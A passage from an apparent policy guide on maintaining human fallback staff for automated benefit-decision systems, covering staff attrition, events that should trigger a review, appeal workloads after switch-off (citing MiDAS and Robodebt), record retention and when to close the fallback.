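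Cutting staff by not replacing people who leave is kinder than dismissal, but the deployer doesn't choose whom it loses. At the 20% a year that Siemiatkowski describes, about half of the original staff would be gone after three years. They may include the only two people who know how to issue a payment by hand, and no new staff would have arrived to learn from them. IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026 because, according to its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, "the well simply dries up" in three to five years without new recruits.

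### Changes that should reopen the decision

A decision to keep, reduce or retire a fallback is only as sound as the figures it is based on, and several ordinary events change those figures.

| Change | Effect on the comparison |
| --- | --- |
| Growth in use | Each failure does more harm, and the same staff prevent a smaller share of it |
| A new model version | The old failure rate no longer applies, and errors may fall on different people |
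| A new supplier | The backup may now depend on the same company as the main system |
| Staff cuts | The fallback prevents less, even if the budget for drills is unchanged |
| A new use or a new group of users | The loss per failure may rise from an inconvenience to missed rent |

Growth is the easiest of these to overlook because nothing breaks. Suppose a failure would cost $40 million and the fallback would prevent 40% of that, leaving $24 million of harm. If the number of claimants doubles, the failure would cost $80 million and the same staff may prevent only 20%, leaving $64 million. The fallback still saves $16 million per failure, so the original comparison has the same result. But the deployer also has to ask whether a larger fallback would now be worth its extra cost, and it probably would be.

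The agency can reopen the decision quickly by updating the figures in its launch estimate, running the test most closely related to the change, and having the fallback's manager sign the result. It should do this before switching to a new model or supplier.

### After the system is switched off

The Blueprint asks deployers to maintain the fallback for as long as the system is in use. That is slightly too short, because a system's decisions can still need review or correction after it stops making them. Michigan was still reviewing MiDAS's fraud findings nearly two years after the state stopped making them automatically, and Australia was still refunding Robodebt payments after it abandoned the scheme.

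An agency can estimate in advance how much ordinary work will remain after it switches the system off. Suppose it receives 40 appeals a week, and claimants appeal on average eight weeks after a decision. On the day of the switch-off, about 320 appeals are still to come. If another 140 are waiting in the backlog and each appeal takes three hours, the remaining work is 1,380 hours, or nearly a year of one employee's time.

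A fault that affected everyone creates much more work. At three hours each, reviewing Michigan's 40,195 unappealed computer-only cases would have kept about 40 people busy for two years. An agency that has just switched off a bad system needs more reviewers for a while, at the time when letting them go would be most natural. It should set money aside for them at launch, because the system will produce no savings to pay for them once it is off.

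The reviewers need to be able to reconstruct old decisions, so they need the records the system used, the rules or model version in force on the day, and a way to read them after the supplier's contract ends. The agency should put this access in the contract from the start. It also has to compare its deletion schedule with the deadlines for appeals, because a claimant with 18 months to appeal would lose the evidence if files were erased after a year. If a new system takes over the old data, somebody has to remove the wrong flags before the transfer so that claimants don't have to fight the same accusations again.

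The agency can close the fallback once the time for appeals has run out, a random sample of unappealed decisions has shown no widespread fault, and courts have finished with any claims. It should also confirm that corrections have arrived, including money owed to people who have moved or died, because a claimant who wins an appeal on the last day still needs somebody to send the payment.
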